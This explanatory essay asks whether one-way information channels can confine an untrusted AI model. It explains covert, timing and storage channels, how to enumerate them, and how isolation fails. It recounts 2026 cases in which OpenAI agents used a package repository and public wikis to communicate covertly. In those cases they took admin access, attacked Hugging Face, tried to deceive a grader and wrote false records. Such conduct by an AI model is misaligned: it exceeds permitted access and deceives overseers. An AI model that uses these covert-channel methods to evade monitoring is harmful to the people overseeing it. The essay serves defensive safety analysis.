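# Can one-way information channels limit an untrusted model's ability to scheme?

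## What scheming needs and what a one-way channel is

A one-way channel lets information pass in only one direction. Governments have long used such channels to move data into classified networks without letting secrets out. The idea matters for AI safety because people might be able to get useful work out of a model they do not trust by restricting what it can remember, send and find out. A language model affects the world only through its outputs, and its only information about its present circumstances comes from its training and input. An operator who controls these flows of information might keep a badly motivated model from doing much damage, even without knowing its motives.

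A model is *untrusted* if its operators cannot rule out that it pursues aims of its own. It may still be harmless. A *call* is one run of the model, from the input it receives to the end of its output. An AI agent is a model that works through a task by issuing commands and reading the results. Each result begins a new call, so an agent makes many calls, and the transcript passed from each call to the next is its memory.

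*Scheming* is covertly pursuing aims the operators would reject while appearing to cooperate. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) similarly describes it as pretending to be aligned while hiding another agenda. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, divide it into misalignment (the system's goals differ from what its developers or deployers intend) and covertness (it conceals its activities, objectives or capabilities from human oversight). A model that openly refuses an instruction may be misaligned, but it is not scheming. They searched more than 183,000 transcripts that users had posted on X and found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them catastrophic. The count includes behaviour that showed only one of the two elements, and it covers only what users noticed and posted, so it is a poor guide to how often models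 scheme. It does show that such behaviour now occurs outside laboratory tests.

### The steps of a scheme

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, names three components that make scheming possible: misalignment, goal-directedness (pursuing the same goals across many situations) and situational awareness (knowing a good deal about one's own circumstances and acting on that knowledge). *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list, but instead of misalignment it includes the ability to recognise scheming as a sensible strategy. Restricting channels cannot remove aims or reasoning ability that a model acquired in training. Situational awareness is a more promising target, since much of it comes from the input.

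Some experimental evidence suggests that a model's input affects whether it schemes. Ruan and colleagues tested five models in 400 scenarios, varying the goals, pressures, hints and oversight described in the instructions. Adding an explicit long-term goal raised the rate of scheming more than any other change, and hints about how to pursue the goal helped models act on scheming thoughts. But some models schemed at non-trivial rates with all of these factors switched off. The study also included only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed during a trial run, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use.

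A scheme that unfolds over time needs a motive, an opportunity, and five steps that each depend on information getting from one place to another.

| Step | Flow the step needs | Where the flow usually runs |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about its situation | From outside into the call | Instructions, documents, search results, file names, dates |
| Keeping a plan | From one call to a later call | Transcripts, notes, saved files, summaries of earlier work |
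| Coordinating with other copies | From one call to other calls, often at the same time | Shared files, messages, one copy's output in another's input |
| Sending something out | From the call to a person or system outside | The answer itself, and any action taken through a tool |
| Seeing whether it worked | From outside back to a later call | Replies, error messages, test results, news of what users did |

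The last row requires a later call because a call, by definition, ends when its output does. A model that keeps no memory between calls can learn what happened to its previous answer only from the new input.

Developers already rely loosely on limits of this sort. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the way it deploys the model limits how far two things can spread between instances: unusual inputs that might trigger misbehaviour, and complex plans with signals for coordinating them. It argued that a misbehaving instance would very probably be unable to cause a catastrophe within a single context window (the text a model can take in at once), so it would have to pass its aims to other sessions through plain-text channels that employees or automatic monitors watch. Anthropic expected at least one person to notice if a large piece of such information reached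 hundreds of instances over a few days. This reasoning depends on the plan being long enough to notice and on somebody looking, so it is much less reassuring about a short signal.

Some kinds of harm don't require most of what the table lists. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use, held that the model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputed the need for stealth, citing two ordinary accidents. In 2012 an erroneous code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In both cases a privileged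 system accepted one bad change that nobody had tried to hide, so a model whose answers go straight into such a system needs only the fourth row of the table to cause severe harm.

Harm can also come from many small acts. One pathway in Anthropic's report is a model that repeatedly does slightly poor work on safety research. Each lapse is simple, and a model consistently inclined to do this could repeat it in every call without storing a plan or signaling to its copies. Restricting information therefore does most to limit schemes that need several steps spread over several calls. An operator needs another safeguard, such as checking the work, against a single disastrous answer or repeated bad ones.

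### Two arrangements

The strictest restriction would let data in and nothing out. Classified networks can run this way, using hardware called a data diode that physically transmits in one direction, because the people who want the data are inside and read it there. The people who want an untrusted model's answers are outside, so a model that can only receive data is useless to them. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) similarly argues that a useful agent is by construction one that may communicate. Once it may, some leakage is unavoidable, since the choice to send a message or stay silent can convey one bit.

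That leaves two arrangements worth building, and they protect against different things.

In the *narrow-answer arrangement*, the operator lets data in freely but restricts what the model can send back. A model might read a company's entire archive of contracts and return, for each, one word from the list "renew", "renegotiate" or "end". The model can learn a great deal about its situation but can send out very little. If copies of the model can communicate only through their answers, they also have little room to coordinate.

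In the *no-feedback arrangement*, a model's answers leave freely, but no information about their effects comes back. A model might write long engineering reports, but no later call would receive the readers' comments, the revised version or the news that a design had failed. The model therefore cannot find out whether a ploy succeeded and adjust the next one. This restriction soon becomes a problem in software work, where an agent normally writes code, runs it and reads the error messages. Each of those messages travels against the permitted direction and is a *return channel*.

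The closest published parallels come from work on "Oracles", hypothetical AI systems that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes an arbitrarily intelligent system that is trying to escape, and offers two designs. The low-bandwidth Oracle picks from a list of answers that its designers believe to be safe, in the extreme case just yes or no. The counterfactual Oracle shuts down before anyone reads its answer. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system scores it against what actually happened. The Oracle is rewarded only on those occasions, so it gains nothing by writing answers that manipulate a reader.

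Both designs work on the system's incentives, so they assume that reward steers it. An operator who buys access to a finished model has no such assurance. Cutting a flow of information has the advantage that it does not depend on the model's goals. Removing all feedback creates a difficulty, however. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an Oracle that always shuts down unrewarded "totally useless", because it would have no incentive to answer well. A model that is already trained will still answer, but improving it requires judging its work, which is a form of feedback.

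### Lampson's bill

The narrow-answer arrangement is a case of the confinement problem, which Lampson (1973) described in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data and wants to be sure that it passes none of the data to the service's owner. Blocking access to files and messages is not enough, because the owner must still receive a bill. If the service computes the bill, it can set the amount to encode some of the data. Restricting the bill's form can cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating the leak takes more drastic measures.

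Lampson first required a confined program to be memoryless, preserving nothing from one call to the next. Otherwise it could collect data and hand them over the next time its owner called it. Total isolation, under which the program calls no other program, would then be enough to confine it. Lampson judged this "quite impractical", since even innocuous requests to the operating system can leak. A less strict rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call other programs if each is either trusted or also confined.

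Lampson's remedy for the bill was masking. The customer works out the bill from the service's published prices, and the service may accept or reject the job, much as in an ordinary purchase order. An operator can likewise mask much of what surrounds an AI model by fixing the price, timing and format of a reply in advance. The operator can't mask the answer, because an operator who could determine it beforehand would not need the model. For the answer, the only option left is Lampson's less demanding alternative, which is to accept some leakage and bound it.

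The recipient of the secret may also be different when the confined program is a schemer. In 1973 the recipient was a human owner. With an untrusted model, it may be another call of the same model, which later reads the answer as part of its input.

Lampson sorted leaks into storage that others can read, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for information at all. Later engineers extended "covert channel" to include misused storage, and the broad sense is the useful one here: a path that carries information although nobody built or approved it for that purpose. Covert channels are easy to confuse with side channels and steganography. Suppose a model sorts medical records, and long records take longer to process. The timing is a *side channel* if anyone who measures it can learn something about the records, although nobody is trying to tell them.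 If the model varies its speed to pass on a message, the timing becomes a covert channel. If the model hides its message in the wording of an ordinary-looking summary, it is using *steganography*, because the operator approved the path and expects text to travel along it but does not know about the hidden message. Usage varies, and Metere calls anything hidden in a message's content covert and anything hidden in its timing or size a side channel, whatever the intent.

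*When AI Finds a Way Through the Walls* (Pinheiro, 2026) recounts an OpenAI report of a real case in which two isolated AI agents exchanged information over a covert channel that nobody had given them.

### Rules about direction

While Lampson looked for leaks, other researchers specified which information flows a system should allow. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula devised a model for the US Department of Defense that ranks programs and files by secrecy. A program may not read anything ranked above it ("no read up") or write to anything ranked below it ("no write down"), so information can move only towards greater secrecy. Kenneth Biba's 1977 model reverses both rules to protect integrity, the assurance that nothing has corrupted the data. Under Biba's rules, a program may not read data less trustworthy than itself or write to anything more trustworthy.

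The no-feedback arrangement fits Bell and LaPadula's rules exactly if the operator ranks information about the answers' effects above the model, because answers then go up and nothing comes down. The narrow-answer arrangement breaks the rules because a model that has read confidential files ranks as high as the files do, so every answer to a less privileged reader is a "write down". The operator makes an exception for these answers and tries to keep it small.

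Both arrangements fare worse under Biba's rules, which bar trusted programs from taking input from a low-integrity source such as an untrusted model. Each arrangement breaks that rule as soon as somebody acts on an answer without checking it. Narrowing the answer at least limits the model's choice of bad actions, which cutting feedback does not do.

### Measuring what leaks

Engineers can measure the size of an exception in *bits*. Suppose someone in a closed room flips a fair coin and turns on a lamp outside the door if it lands heads. Before looking at the lamp, a passer-by faces two equally likely results, and that amount of uncertainty is one bit. *Entropy* extends the measure to results that are not equally likely. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the possible results, where *p* is the probability of each. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits,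 because the passer-by could guess the result fairly well without the lamp.

Now suppose the coin is fair again, but the lamp shows the wrong result one time in ten. Someone who sees the lamp still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the flip. *Mutual information* is the reduction in uncertainty, here 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. It depends on the coin as well as the lamp. With a perfect lamp and the weighted coin it would be 0.47 bits, although the lamp could carry more. *Capacity* is the highest mutual information possible with any coin. It is one bit per flip for the perfect lamp and 0.53 for the faulty one. Capacity is the figure that matters for security, because a sender that wants to leak information will use the channel in the way that leaks the most.

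Noise alone usually slows a leak rather than stopping it. A lamp that is wrong 49 times in 100 has a capacity of about 0.0003 bits per flip, so about 3,500 flips would get one bit through. Lampson pointed out that when a program signals by slowing down a shared computer, suitable coding can get the message through however small the effect, as long as it is not zero. Capacity is zero only when the lamp is wrong 50 times in 100, because it then behaves the same way whatever happens in the room. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined security as a strict form of this condition, which they called noninterference.

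Total leakage is thus at most the capacity per message multiplied by the number of messages. This bound provides less safety than it seems to, according to *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026), which retells the story of the bill with AI agents as the service and its owner. An ordinary program that leaks ten bits doesn't select the most damaging ten, but an agent that reasons can pick out the one fact whose disclosure would do the most damage, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis, and use the whole channel to send it. If the recipient can guess which fact the sender would choose, the sender doesn't even need to name it.

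On this account, limiting bits limits harm only if the designer can also show one of three things: that the sender does not act strategically, that sender and recipient lack the common ground to settle on a damaging fact, or that the remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most damaging fact. The note reports no experiment, and the worry applies less where harm grows with the volume of data, as it does when a thief wants an entire database. A lack of common ground is hard to show for copies of one model, because they share their training and so probably much of their common ground. The capacity condition is also hard to meet. If one patient in a hundred has the diagnosis, the entropy of that fact is about 0.08 bits, while a yes or no can carry a full bit.

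## Listing every path in and out of the model

A limit on leakage covers only the channels that someone has found. If an operator restricts an agent's answers to one bit but overlooks a shared folder, the agent can still send far more than one bit through the folder. Operators should therefore look for every channel before trying to close any, and preferably before anyone builds the system, when a designer can still drop a shared service without breaking whatever depends on it.

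### The shared resource matrix

Early searches for covert channels were mostly ad hoc. *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) replaced them with a table. A shared resource is anything that more than one process (running program) can read or change. The analyst divides each resource into attributes, because one process may be able to learn only whether a file is locked, and another only how large it is. Each attribute gets a row and each operation the system offers gets a column. The analyst writes R in a cell if the operation reads the attribute and M if it modifies it.

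An operation counts as reading an attribute if its result depends on that attribute, even if the operation never displays the value. For example, opening a file counts as reading its lock, because the attempt fails if the file is locked.

Some reads are indirect. Suppose a login operation reads the password file and then updates a list of active users. Any operation that reads the list may reveal something about the passwords, so it gets an R in the password row too. The analyst keeps adding such marks until there are none left to add.

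A row can carry a message only if it contains both an R and an M. For each read in such a row, the analyst reaches one of four conclusions: an approved channel already connects the two processes, the read reveals nothing useful, the sender and receiver are the same process, or a potential covert channel exists. The analyst counts a potential channel as real if they can find a workable scenario for using it, including a way for the sender and receiver to take turns.

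Kemmerer's example is a toy file system with eight operations. A process needs read permission to open a file and write permission to lock it, and locking fails while anyone has the file open. A process with only read permission can therefore send a 1 by opening the file or a 0 by leaving it closed, and a process with only write permission can receive the bit by trying to lock the file, all without changing the file's contents. Kemmerer assessed 28 reads in this system and found four potential channels involving two attributes.

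The same method exposed several channels in the design of a real secure network device. Before allowing for noise, the fastest could carry 5,000 bits per second and a typical one could carry 20. The designers then blocked or slowed the channels.

### The matrix for a coding agent

Suppose a company runs several copies of an untrusted coding agent. Each copy receives a task and returns a code change to a human reviewer. The copies must not communicate with each other or send out anything except the code change. They use seven shared services. One of these, the prompt cache, stores the model's computations for the start of a prompt, so that a later prompt with the same start takes less time to process.

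The operator wants to know who could signal to whom, so this version of the matrix names the parties instead of the operations.

| Service | Shared attribute | Who can change it | Who can observe it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package mirror (an internal store of software libraries) | Which packages it holds | Any copy, if a request makes the mirror fetch a missing package | Every copy | Potential channel between copies |
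| Read-only web access | A website's record of requested addresses | Any copy | The site's owner | Potential channel to outsiders |
| Notes file | Text, length, time of last change | Any copy that can write to it | Any copy that can read it, including in later calls | Approved within a task, potential channel between tasks |
| Logs | Number, length and content of entries | Any copy | Engineers, and programs that process logs | Approved for engineers, uncertain for programs |
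| Job queue | Number and order of waiting jobs | Any copy that submits jobs | Any copy that sees the queue or times its own job | Potential channel between copies |
| Prompt cache | Which openings it holds | Any copy whose text enters a later prompt | Anyone who can time a reply | Potential channel if copies share the cache |
| Shared processor | How busy it is | Any copy | Any copy with a clock | Potential channel between copies |

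The table is incomplete. Web access, for example, needs a second row for page content, which outsiders can change and the agent can read. That row matters most in the no-feedback arrangement, because the agent might learn from a page what happened to its earlier work.

Indirect reads matter because they can give agents information from logs they have no permission to open. Suppose a nightly program summarises the day's errors from the logs and adds the summary to the notes file. Every copy that reads the notes then reads the logs indirectly. Neither the summary program nor the notes file would look suspicious to someone who checked them separately.

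The job queue can carry a signal in two ways. One copy of the model can fill the queue so that another copy's request fails, or it can change a count that the other copy can check. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) distinguishes these two methods. Hiding the count would stop only the second.

The last two rows are instances of the general rule that "any dynamically shared resource is a channel". An engineer who worked on Multics, an early shared operating system, drew that conclusion from a demonstration recalled on the website Multicians. Words typed into one process appeared a little later in another, with a few stray errors. The processes were signalling through page faults, the delays that occur when a program needs data that is not in memory. Demand for the processor or the loading of a disk cache would have worked as well. The rule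 also covers prompt caches, which did not exist then.

A timing channel also requires both sides to have a clock. A model that only produces text can't directly measure a delay, but a coding agent that can run commands usually can. Kemmerer calculated that, with a clock that counted microseconds, two processes taking turns on an otherwise idle processor could pass up to 6,369 bits per second if each switch took a millisecond. Other programs using the processor would reduce the rate.

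### How reading can send a message

Two of the seven services are read-only, meaning that the agents cannot edit their content. A request to either service can still leave a trace, so these services may not be as harmless as they look.

Opening a web page also sends data to the site. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the site receives the full address requested, and that sites commonly log these addresses. An address can include a search term or other text, so an agent that chooses its own addresses can write to the log of any site it can reach.

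Other agents may be able to see the trace that a request leaves in the package mirror. Suppose the mirror fetches a library from the internet the first time anyone asks for it, then keeps a copy. If one agent requests an obscure library, a second agent can later see that library in the mirror's list, or notice that it downloads unusually quickly. The first agent has changed what the second one sees, even though it only read from the mirror.

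The operator could fill the mirror with a fixed set of libraries and block it from fetching others, so that requests would not change the list. Gligor notes that allocating resources in advance, or giving each group of users its own share, removes some channels but can reduce performance. A fixed set of libraries would not deal with the mirror's logs or the slower downloads caused by heavy use, so those need their own rows.

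Refusing a request can also leak information. Unix, a widely used family of operating systems, does not allow users to delete a folder that still contains files. In an example from Gligor, a program with access to secrets adds a file to a folder or removes one, and a less privileged user then tries to delete the folder. The user can tell which the program did by whether an error message appears. The designers could close this channel only by changing the deletion rule, which existing software may depend on.

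### Five kinds of covert channel

Sorting channels by what the sender varies gives the analyst a checklist for every row. The kinds overlap, and Gligor says that even the two traditional categories, storage and timing channels, have no fundamental theoretical distinction. Suppose Ana can see the weather and wants to tell Ben, who works in a windowless room, whether it is raining. She already sends him a report at noon each day.

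*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) proposes an operating system for AI agents, and the right-hand column of the table gives the closest measure in that system. Before an agent starts, it must declare which files, websites and tools its task requires, and the system then builds an interface containing only those.

| Kind | How Ana could signal rain | Closest measure in AgenticOS |
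|---|---|---|
| Storage | Move a magnet to the left side of a shared noticeboard | Give the agent access only to declared files and services |
| Timing | Send the report at 12:05 instead of 12:00 | Release requests in fixed time windows |
| Size | Write two pages instead of one | Pad outputs to fixed-size blocks |
| Ordering | Reverse the order of two names in a list | Require a fixed template or a choice from set options |
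| Presence | Send no report | Limit how often the agent can make requests |

Zhao and colleagues treat ordering as a form of content selection, in which an agent chooses among several legitimate summaries, phrasings or orders. They accept that covert channels "cannot be completely eliminated" and aim to make the remaining ones slow and easy to monitor.

Each measure still leaves the agent some choice. A fixed window hides the exact minute of a request, but the agent can choose which window to use. Padding hides small differences in length, but a two-block message is still longer than a one-block message. Limiting requests caps how often the agent can signal by sending a request or staying silent, but doesn't remove those signals. To remove them, the operator would have to send something in every window, using filler whenever the agent had nothing to send.

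AgenticOS also checks for harmful combinations of permitted steps. An agent might fetch private data, summarise it, save the summary in an approved document and then upload the document. Each step could be legitimate even though the sequence leaks private data. This check serves much the same purpose as adding indirect reads to the matrix. AgenticOS is a conceptual design with no measurements, so the suggestion that the remaining channels would be hard to exploit is untested.

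### What the matrix misses

Kemmerer claimed that the matrix increases confidence that an analyst has found every channel, but does not guarantee it. The most obvious way to miss one is to leave out a row or an operation. Gligor compares two analyses of three internal variables in Xenix, a version of Unix. One applied the matrix to the reference manuals, and the other used an automated tool on the source code of Secure Xenix. The analysis based on the manuals missed about half of the relevant operations for one variable and a third for another. An operator who rents a model from another company is in a similar position, since the documentation may contain little about how the company shares caches and processors among customers.

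Timing channels are especially easy to leave out. *Detecting Covert Channels*, a University of Texas lecture, states that the matrix works for storage channels but not for timing channels. Kemmerer did find a timing channel with it, but only after adding a clock and an operation for giving up the processor. The method also assumes a single processor that runs one process at a time. Modern AI services run many processes at once, which creates more shared attributes, such as the connections between processors and memory.

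Some channels appear only when programmers turn a design into working software. In Kemmerer's toy system, the list of processes that have a file open can grow without limit. In working software, the list has a maximum length, and a process that fills it causes an error that other processes can notice.

A matrix based on a design also misses paths opened by software flaws, because it describes only what the software is supposed to do. In 2026, OpenAI found that agents had communicated through an internal package service, and that a previously unknown flaw in the same service had opened a further path. An analyst could have anticipated the first path by listing what the agents shared, but no list of intended operations would have included the second. The operator therefore needs to update the matrix after every change to the system and should assume that it is still incomplete.

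Operators should be particularly careful about labeling a path an "approved channel" when the model is untrusted. Kemmerer could disregard a covert channel between two processes that were already allowed to communicate, since it gave them nothing new. But a company that lets a model send summaries to a customer has not agreed to let it hide messages in them. For each approved path, the operator should record what it is allowed to carry as well as whom it connects.

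### Noninterference

The matrix starts from the attributes that processes share. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, started instead from the users who must not affect each other. They wanted to avoid tracing possible flows because it produces many cases that can't occur. For example, Gligor reports that an automated analysis of SCOMP, a secure operating system, flagged 68 flows, of which only 14 caused covert channels.

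Under their definition, user A does not interfere with user B if deleting all of A's commands from any sequence of users' commands would not change the output B sees afterwards. In one of their examples, B asks about a file that did not exist at the start. If the commands that create and delete the file must not interfere with B, the system has to tell B that the file does not exist, even if someone has since created it.

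The package mirror fails this test. Agent A requests a new library, and agent B then asks for the list. If A had not made its request, B's list would be one item shorter. One such case proves interference, but ruling it out requires a proof that covers every possible sequence, which testing cannot provide.

Even a proof covers only the outputs that its formal model includes. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that their model captured all the information the system gave its users, and they did not try to describe what users might learn in other ways. If the formal model leaves out response times, a system can satisfy the definition and still have a timing channel.

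Working systems rarely meet this standard in full. In 1993 Gligor thought that proving noninterference by hand might be impractical for large systems, and suitable automated tools did not yet exist. Proof methods have improved since then. Zhao and colleagues point to seL4, a small operating-system core for which researchers have proved isolation properties. But better proofs cannot remove the interference that comes from sharing. Gligor concluded that covert channels will appear under any specification as long as processes share processors, memory and other hardware. Giving every agent its own hardware would help, but few operators would pay for that for every task.

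The operator also wants some influence to get through. For example, a model's answer should reach a reviewer, but only after a checking program has approved it. Basic noninterference cannot express such a rule, in which A may affect C only through B. *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies* (Reid, 2019) describes a 1992 report by John Rushby as the accepted extension for such rules. The basic form still suits parties that need no contact, such as two copies of the agent working on unrelated tasks.

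Interference differs from a covert channel, however. Hélouët and Roumy (2011), in *Covert channel detection using Information Theory*, define a covert channel as one through which two cooperating users can send messages of any length. They point out that interference can happen without cooperation and may occur only once. By their definition, a system that leaks one bit and then stops has interference but no covert channel. An operator of an untrusted model should still count that bit, given how much damage one well-chosen fact can do.

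## How agents meant to be isolated communicated in 2026

In 2026, more than a thousand AI agents that OpenAI had tried to isolate from one another exchanged messages through a package mirror. Another group of OpenAI's agents used public wikis. Both groups left long written records, so investigators could work out how much the agents sent and what they used the channels for.

### The isolation OpenAI intended

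The larger case began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran each attempt in its own container, a closed-off software environment with its own files and tools. Agents installed software from an internal copy of Artifactory, a commercial package repository, instead of from public sites. Some other work in the same environment also had limited web access through a central cache.

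According to OpenAI, these controls guarded against uncontrolled outbound traffic, forbidden destinations and network activity that staff could not see or trace. None of these risks involves agents contacting each other. Agents in separate containers used the same repository, and OpenAI had given many of them the same credentials for it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Artifactory does not appear to be designed to keep its users' activity separate. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation on OpenAI's premises with a researcher from Redwood Research.

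### From one note to a message board

An agent in training left the first note on May 12, before the ExploitGym runs at issue. Its task depended on a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a request in the repository. The next day other agents began finding such notes, and they later added their own. The shared credentials already allowed the agents to write to the repository, so they did not need to exploit any flaw.

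By May 26, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the repository, relying partly on information from the board. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the repository. Their activity overloaded it on July 4, and OpenAI took it offline the next day. On July 6, the company switched to a fresh copy, which erased all the messages. It also removed the shared credentials from new work and limited the requests agents could make.

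Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7, and on July 8 agents set up new message boards in the rebuilt repository. They now stored text in a different attribute of the service, which METR found required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Kemmerer's matrix gives each attribute its own row because blocking one way of writing to a shared service achieves little if another remains.

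OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. By July 13, roughly 1,200 of them had used the main board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own commands on its production servers and copied private data and code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and found evidence of a link to Hugging Face the next day.

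The board could carry much more than short notes. METR's copy holds about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of some 6,000 files, each split across hundreds or thousands of entries. A limit on entry length would therefore have done little to restrict how much an agent could post without a limit on the number of entries.

### Why the agents looked for help

The agents mostly discussed tasks that they could not do. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible.

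Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. This makes it harder to tell why they joined, because an agent with an impossible task may keep working longer and so have more time to find the board. But METR read the agents' reasoning and found that the agent that started the main board had asked for help only after concluding that its task was impossible.

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unusual internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. For these tests, OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. Other models may not all behave this way, but developers generally want agents to be persistent and to work well together.

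### What pooling added

Within hours of starting the main board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the task. They did not simply submit these answers, because they believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check. Much of what the agents did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an effort to learn about or deceive the grader they imagined.

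An agent working alone could not have learned how OpenAI graded its answer, because it stopped running once it submitted. But some agents arranged for information about the grading to reach others through the board after the senders had stopped. One message contained part of the command that started the grader. The board thus became a return channel that gave later agents feedback on the grading.

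The board also served as memory. The agent that started it passed its research notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent later coordinated work by hundreds of agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR traced the assignments of nine to this newer agent, either directly or through other agents.

Pooling also allowed risky experiments. Agents with little of their budget left volunteered, sometimes under pressure from other agents, for tests that could ruin their own chance of success but might help the rest. A single discovery could also redirect the group. One agent found exposed Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and posted them. After it found a way into the company's servers the next day, hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join in.

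METR thinks even long-running agents of similar ability working alone probably could not have reached some of these milestones. It is less sure how much coordination helped the agents towards their actual goal. By July 13 they had found no general way to deceive the grader and had wasted effort on false alarms, mistaken identities and conflicts over shared files.

In a controlled experiment, *Colosseum* (2026) gave groups of agents a joint task with a known best result and measured collusion by how far the group fell short of it. Most of the models tended to collude when the experimenters created a secret channel. But talking often did not lead to success here either, because the models planned to collude in their messages and then chose actions that did not carry out the plan. As a result, the joint task suffered little.

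### The warnings and the repairs

OpenAI had several chances to stop the messaging before agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Did not yet understand the wider implications |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the repository as a message board | Decided that the run did not have to stop |
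| July 5 | Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the repository | Rebuilt it and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity by internal accounts | Began shutting down ExploitGym that day |

OpenAI acknowledged that the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board, although another team had seen it in May. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained in a letter to the company that evaluations had continued after the May breach and after both later alerts. His complaint is largely fair, though OpenAI paused some evaluations in early July.

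These events weaken Anthropic's argument that somebody would notice a complex plan spreading among many instances. People at OpenAI did notice the messaging, but it continued. Noticing protects an operator only if the people who see the messages understand why they matter and have the authority to stop the run.

OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines (simulated separate computers) behind two independent layers of network controls. High-risk agents are not allowed to reach the internet directly or through another system, except for a cached service that some tasks need. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the other services these agents can still reach.

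Automated monitors now examine agents' reasoning and actions during the training and testing of OpenAI's most advanced models. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a concern. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight about agents that discussed their plans openly, so it is weaker evidence about agents that reason less explicitly.

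Most of the network changes are meant to stop agents from reaching the internet. Internet access is easier to define and block than communication between agents. For example, if several agents share the cached web service, they could use it to send each other signals, as they can with a package mirror.

### The public wikis

On September 4, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen described the other case in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. They found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on DSE Wiki, a German-language site with only 20 other edits in the past decade. The published dataset is smaller, with 14,666 edits under 3,103 names, according to TechSpot. The agents chose their own names, so the number of names is not a reliable count of agents.

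The agents were using the web to answer timed series of questions, usually five per series. OpenAI allowed the agents to read web pages but not write to them. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) blames an apparent assumption in the sandbox that a request to read a page never changes anything. On some old websites, such a request can make changes.

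From May 24 the agents posted lists of links useful for their tasks. On June 16 they began addressing each other directly, and they made about 13,000 edits over the following week. They asked for answers, pooled results and shared advice on getting around their restrictions. They also got feedback through the wiki. When an administrator began deleting their pages, one agent noticed the pattern and made a backup that would survive longer.

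OpenAI confirmed on September 5 that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards and said that such incidents called for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE, the company said it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question" and would normally discuss such questions in research publications.

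Someone at OpenAI may have known much earlier. Internet addresses linked to the company first appeared in the wiki's traffic on June 21. The agents abruptly stopped editing the next day, though they briefly resumed in July. If OpenAI employees made those visits, they had evidence that agents were evading a restriction to communicate almost a week before on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue.

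Fortune (2026) reported that agents had reached 12 websites besides the wiki, with activity before and after the period the researchers first described. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers were still finding more.

Von Arx and colleagues believe that these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face. The wiki case is a useful comparison because its agents had ordinary, harmless search tasks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*. Their illicit communication therefore can't be explained by the possibility that a hacking test makes agents more willing to break rules. A time limit and the prospect of getting answers from others seem to have been enough to prompt it.

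### Whether the agents were scheming

METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during its busiest hour of recruitment. The model tagged 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as looking for solutions or for records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. These categories overlap, and METR did not have time to check them closely, but overall they clearly show that the agents were trying to pass their tasks.

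The agents did show some signs of scheming. Many recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their task, yet very few held back. They also tried to deceive the grader, and about 7% of the transcripts contain false records that agents created while testing ways to deceive it. None alerted a human, and METR found at most six that considered doing so.

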